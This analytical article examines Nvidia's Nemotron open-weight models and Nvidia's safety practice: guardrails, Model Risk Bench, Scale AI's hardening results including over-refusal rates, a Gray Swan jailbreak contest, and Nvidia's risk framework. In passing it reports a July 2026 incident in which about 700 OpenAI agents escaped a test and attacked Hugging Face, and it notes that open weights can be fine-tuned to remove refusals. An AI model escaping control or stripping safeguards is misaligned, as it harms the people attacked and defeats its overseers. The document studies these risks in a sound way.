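The national argument comes mainly from Huang, rather than Catanzaro or Cohen. Chinese companies led the field in open models by 2025, while most large American companies had turned to closed ones. At a conference in Washington that October, Huang warned that if Americans withdrew completely from China, they might be "ill-prepared" for the day when Chinese software "permeates the world". He was also arguing for continuing to do business in China. It was Gizmodo that connected the warning to Nemotron.

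On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced its latest open models as a way "to advance U.S. technology leadership". The title of a company blog post that day, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), also emphasized the benefit to America. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) linked the future of open-weight AI to a more commercial goal, keeping CUDA relevant.

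Less than six weeks earlier, Briski had offered Nemotron to Europeans as a basis for their own "sovereign intelligence". The two messages are consistent if the aim is for the rest of the world to build on American models and chips instead of Chinese ones. That aim may appeal less to a European government that wants to depend on neither country.

Catanzaro and Cohen don't appear to have used the argument. In the 2025 podcast, Catanzaro praised Alibaba's Qwen models, along with Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for helping the field. His view is hard to reconcile with a strict national contest, since anyone in China can download Nemotron too. Publishing can help American models become the most widely used, but it also gives away much of any technical lead.

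*Open-Source Speed Demon* called Nemotron 3 Super the first leading open-weight model from the United States since Meta's Llama 4. Chinese models still had the highest scores among open-weight models in November 2026, so the argument depends more on what Nvidia may achieve than on its results so far.

### Who uses the models

ByteByteGo, which worked with Catanzaro on its article, reports that the Nemotron family has passed 100 million downloads. Total downloads are a weak measure of use because automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly. Lambert tracks how quickly downloads grow after a release, which allows a fairer comparison between old and new models. In January 2026 he said that Nemotron 3 Nano was on course to be among the ten most downloaded models ever in its size range. He said OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were "totally off the charts" by the same measure.

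Models that other companies build are better evidence, because building them takes work. Briski cites ServiceNow, a business software company that released its own model, Apriel, and training environments for its tools. According to Kantrowitz, the AI search company Perplexity has used Nemotron's techniques to optimise its models. Briski said even large model developers with their own software are eager for the datasets and reinforcement learning environments. Generating that data takes a lot of computing time, which Nvidia has already paid for.

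Nvidia's own lists of users are harder to judge. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Debuts Nemotron 3 Family of Open Models* (2025), a copy of a company announcement, lists 13 early adopters, from Accenture to Zoom, but not how much each one uses the models. Nvidia has also said PayPal made its AI services 50% more efficient with Nemotron. Many of these companies are Nvidia's partners. The Decoder saw Western industry moving towards closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

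None of this shows that Nemotron has increased GPU sales. ServiceNow might have bought as much computing time to run Qwen or GPT-OSS.

### Will Nvidia keep doing it?

Meta's history with Llama shows the risk of relying on a company's open models. Llama was the leading American family of open-weight models, and Nvidia built on it. Lambert told Catanzaro that Mark Zuckerberg had argued very well for open models and then "changed his mind". By December 2025 Meta had stopped updating Llama, and Constellation Research thought it might be turning to proprietary models. Meta later returned to open models, and Delgado's December 2026 post lists Muse Spark Open among the large ones that people can run on Nvidia's desktop machines. But developers who had relied on Llama spent a long time not knowing whether there would be another version.

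Catanzaro thinks Nvidia's self-interest makes it more dependable. He says Nvidia can be more open because it sells systems, while an AI company may need to charge for its model. He points to CUDA, which Nvidia supported for more than a decade before most people saw why it mattered. Briski cites the published roadmap as a reason to rely on Nvidia. In December 2025, she said developers can't rely on a model if its maker has released only one and has no plan for the next. She noted that OpenAI had gone more than five years between open models.

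Nvidia has mostly followed its roadmap, but late. Briski told Stack Overflow that Super would come out in early February 2026 and Ultra around April. Nvidia released Super about a month late and Ultra about two months late, which are modest delays for models of this size.

The bigger risk is that Nvidia's interest changes. Catanzaro said the company increased its effort because closed AI was doing well and open AI "could use some more energy". If Meta, OpenAI and others supplied enough good open models that ran well on Nvidia's chips, the market would grow without Nemotron, and Nvidia could do its chip research in private.

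Nemotron's success could also cause trouble for Nvidia, because some of Nvidia's biggest customers sell AI models. Briski told Kantrowitz that Nvidia is "not going for AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and that enough other companies are trying to build it. This reassures the customers, but it also suggests a limit on how good Nvidia would want Nemotron to become. Nvidia has never promised to make everything open. *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, a company post from March 2026, says that AI needs both kinds of model.

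If Nvidia stopped giving its models away, developers could keep using the recent models they had already downloaded, but Nvidia could order them to delete the main pre-training collections.

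## What the leaders say and do about safety

Briski, Cohen and Catanzaro have said much less in public about safety than about openness, and most of what they have said about safety concerns companies that deploy Nemotron. In April 2023, Cohen introduced NeMo Guardrails, software that puts checks around a language model. Briski has written about guardrails for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. She also wrote the post that announced Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026). Catanzaro's point that companies can run Nemotron offline is about protecting their data, not protecting other people from what the model might help a user do.

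None of the three appears to have spoken publicly about catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or about AI systems escaping human control. Briski's remark that Nvidia is "not going for AGI" comes closest, but she was describing the company's strategy, not making a safety commitment. Huang has taken a position on these dangers, but the three may not share it.

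### Checks around the model

In *Right on Track*, his launch post on Nvidia's blog, Cohen presented NeMo Guardrails as a tool chatbot developers could use to keep conversations on topic, keep answers accurate and appropriate, and let chatbots connect only to outside applications known to be safe.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia paper, describes five points where the software can run checks. Suppose a bank uses a Nemotron model to answer customers' questions. An input check examines the customer's message first, and can reject it or hide sensitive details such as an account number. A dialog check then decides whether the model should write a reply, give a prepared answer or take some action. If the system looks up bank documents, a retrieval check can remove unsuitable passages before the model reads them. An execution check covers the inputs and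 outputs of other programs, such as one that looks up a balance. An output check can block or edit the answer before the customer sees it. If one check fails, another may still catch the problem.

Some of these checks use a second, smaller model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Nvidia made its early Aegis content-safety models by fine-tuning Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on its own dataset, and later switched to Gemma. In January 2025 Briski announced three ready-made checks for companies building agents. They detect harmful content, conversations that leave approved topics, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

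The bank can protect itself from a malicious customer this way because it controls the software. Someone who downloads the weights to misuse them can leave the checks out. Even for well-meaning companies, the checks take work. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, lists monitoring, access controls and safeguards against inappropriate content among the jobs a company takes over when it runs an open-weight model itself.

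### Model Risk Bench

In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on the risks that companies take on with open-weight models. It divides them into five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives examples of each. Data protection includes model theft, and human-AI interaction includes deception and sycophancy. Content includes self-harm, child safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and explosive weapons.

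Model Risk Bench adds tests and remedies to these definitions. According to Techkoll, the security company Alice is supplying seven open datasets based on real attacks, and Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety, is supplying a dozen tests. IT之家 reports that Cisco contributed models and tools for tasks such as checking code and protecting personal information. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is working with Nvidia on monitors for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. A company is supposed to test a model, train it further to fix any weaknesses, and test it again.

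Loss of control is not among the five areas. Gray Swan's own *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses almost the same five headings, but calls them "general risks" and has a separate group of catastrophic risks, which are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Leaving out loss of control makes sense in guidance for a bank or a hospital, whose everyday problems are leaked data and biased decisions. But it means Model Risk Bench does not test whether a model is safe to release publicly.

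Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index alongside the risk definitions. Models earn credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker, and tests closed models through their developers' own services. Closed models may therefore benefit from filters that the open ones lack, but the comparison is reasonable because an attacker faces the same difference.

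### Scale AI's experiment

The most detailed evidence on the remedies comes from *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. A model can look safe by refusing everything, so Scale AI's researchers paired requests that a model should decline with similar, legitimate ones that it should complete. For example, a model should summarise public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, but not explain how to cause one.

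To test dangerous requests, Scale used its own FORTRESS benchmark, which contains 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. For profiling, in which a model sorts people by inferred traits such as religion or national origin, Scale built a new test with 260 requests, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. Another test measured whether a model would follow planted instructions that waste tokens and increase the user's bill.

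| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score on dangerous requests, with reasoning (lower is better) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score on dangerous requests, without reasoning | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal of harmless look-alikes, with reasoning | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Profiling requests declined | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 8% | 59% |
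| Lawful versions completed | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Token-wasting instructions ignored | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 47% | 93% |

The training worked, but Bolt still failed to decline about four in ten profiling requests. It declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and law enforcement, which Scale had left out of the training data, so the training had an effect beyond its specific examples. The profiling training took only 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

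Lightning became safer partly by refusing more. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered its risk score to 20.8 without making it refuse more harmless requests. The later stages, which taught it to prefer better answers over worse ones, lowered the score to 15.3 but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Its accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not fall.

Letting Lightning reason before it answered lowered its risk score more than the training did. Reasoning cut the untrained model's score from 56.4 to 25.8, while training without reasoning cut it only to 38.1. A company that turns reasoning off to save money therefore gives up much of the protection. Scale also tested whether Lightning would point out that a question lacked a necessary fact. It did so 86% of the time with reasoning and 37% without. Scale had not trained the model for this, so these two figures don't measure the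 effect of training.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) advertises the same kind of training as a service for businesses and government agencies. The company also chose the risks, trained the models and built most of the tests, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence than further results from Scale.

Gray Swan's results are less favourable to Nvidia. From 16 to 27 November 2026, it ran a public contest in which 4,508 people tried to make anonymous AI models break their rules. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result of the 24 ranked models. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 2.8% across the contest and 0.3% against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Gray Swan is a partner in Nvidia's risk project, so it has no obvious reason to make Nemotron look bad.

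Scale, however, says that Super VL gives fewer harmful responses on FORTRESS than comparable open models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both findings could be right, because FORTRESS uses a fixed list of prompts, while people in a contest can change their approach when one fails. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which appears to describe Gray Swan's tracker, reports that open-weight models did worst as a group, so the weakness is not unique to Nvidia.

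### What would stop a release?

Nvidia published its framework for frontier risk in a 2025 paper by Simkin and colleagues. Briski, Cohen and Catanzaro are not among the paper's four authors. The framework applies from August 2025. Simkin and colleagues start from the position that Nvidia was not then developing frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the most advanced existing models.

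Nvidia first rates each model's risk from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's risk level. At level 3 and below, engineers document the results. A level 4 model requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and a level 5 model requires approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

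Nvidia does not appear to have published Nemotron's level. Text generation alone would count as level 2, but a "wide variety" of distinct capabilities counts as level 4, and undefined capabilities count as level 5. Nemotron models write code, use tools and answer questions on almost any subject, so level 4 or 5 seems right. The choice between those two levels determines whether anyone outside the business unit has to agree to a release.

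In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard by multiplying three numbers:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Each number can be at most 4, so the highest possible score is 64. Severity is the sum of scores for how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. The observability score is higher for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The formula has no term for how many people would be harmed, so a brief attack that killed thousands could score lower on severity than a permanent but minor fault.

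In one example, a disinformation hazard falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block harmful prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add a hidden watermark to its output. Nvidia can do this on its own servers, but it can't make someone who has downloaded the weights keep the prompt filter or the rate limit. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once a model is available for download.

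The framework does not appear to set a score or a test result that would automatically block a release. The ethics committee could presumably refuse to approve a level 5 model. If a model showed frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia would at first restrict its weights to essential staff. The last resort is to withdraw or delete the model, which would not remove copies other people already had.

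The paper lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Loss of control is missing here too, although the paper recommends human oversight in critical systems and limits on an agent's ability to set its own goals.

They also say that Nvidia records its risk evaluations in model cards, the documents it publishes with each model. But Nvidia does not appear to have reported tests of dangerous capabilities in Nemotron's model cards. These tests measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon if it didn't refuse. Nvidia's top-priority check before release is Garak, an open-source scanner that tries known attacks on a model. Garak can show that a model is easy to trick, but not how much harm it could do afterwards. The potential harm matters more than how easily the model is tricked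 when its weights are open, because a user may be able to remove the refusals.

### Can safeguards survive an open release?

Nvidia argues that openness improves safety. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* (July 2026) says that safety depends on the whole system around an agent, including its permissions, guardrails and logs, and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". If the tools are open, many defenders can inspect, test and improve them. Deployers can also add safeguards that suit their own use, since a hospital and a software company face different dangers.

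The alliance's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The attackers were about 700 of OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, an open-weight model succeeded in the defence where closed tools failed. The incident supports Nvidia's argument because an open model was useful for defence and keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show what would happen if anyone could download a model as capable as the attackers.

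The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that develops guidance on AI, notes that people can misuse closed models too, but their providers can monitor use and may be able to respond faster. When OpenAI or Anthropic discovers a new kind of misuse, it can block an account or change the model for everyone. Nvidia can publish a safer version of Nemotron, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

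In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* described five current practices: filtering the training data, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Once the weights are public, a developer no longer controls monitoring or access, so it must rely on the safeguards it built into the model and on its decision about whether to release the model.

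Post-training is a weak protection by itself, because users can train the model again. Simkin and colleagues say that for frontier models Nvidia would restrict fine-tuning in its own NeMo software, partly to stop users from training a model to refuse fewer dangerous requests. But people can fine-tune open weights with other software. Scale's low training costs help companies that want a safer model, but they also suggest that making a model less safe need not be expensive. Nvidia has also dropped the licence clause that penalised users for removing guardrails from Nemotron.

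Filtering the training data should be a longer-lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. Nvidia says it excludes data that could make misuse more likely, but its paper gives only one example, known images of child sexual abuse. The paper would be more reassuring if it said whether Nvidia also removes detailed material on biological weapons.

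Nvidia has a good answer to the objection for its current models: more capable open-weight models from Chinese companies are already available, so withholding Nemotron would probably prevent little misuse. This answer gets weaker as Nemotron improves, and Nvidia promises "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks from Nemotron 4 Super. Under the framework's definition, a frontier model must exceed the best models in the world, so a model that only equalled them would not qualify.

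### Huang and the calls to slow down

Huang has defended open models much more publicly than Briski, Cohen or Catanzaro. On 24 July 2026 he used his first post on X to share an industry letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, according to ComplexDiscovery. The letter asked the American government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". SiliconANGLE quotes Huang as writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

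After OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed security incidents, some of the industry's leaders called for slower AI development. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk among those warning that AI could slip out of human control. Huang has played down such scenarios and wants companies to add safety measures while they keep developing AI. In September 2026 Nvidia released a platform for monitoring and containing AI agents, and its dozens of partners include Anthropic.

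Huang's approach depends on safety measures improving as fast as the models do. Altman and Amodei doubt this will happen without a slowdown. Nvidia would lose chip sales if its customers trained fewer or smaller models, which is a reason to be cautious about Huang's optimism, but not to think he is wrong.

His position is harder to defend for open models than for closed ones. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can restrict it while working on better safeguards. With open weights, the safeguards have to be good enough on the day of release. Huang wants open models at the frontier, but Nvidia wrote its 2025 risk framework on the basis that it wasn't building any.
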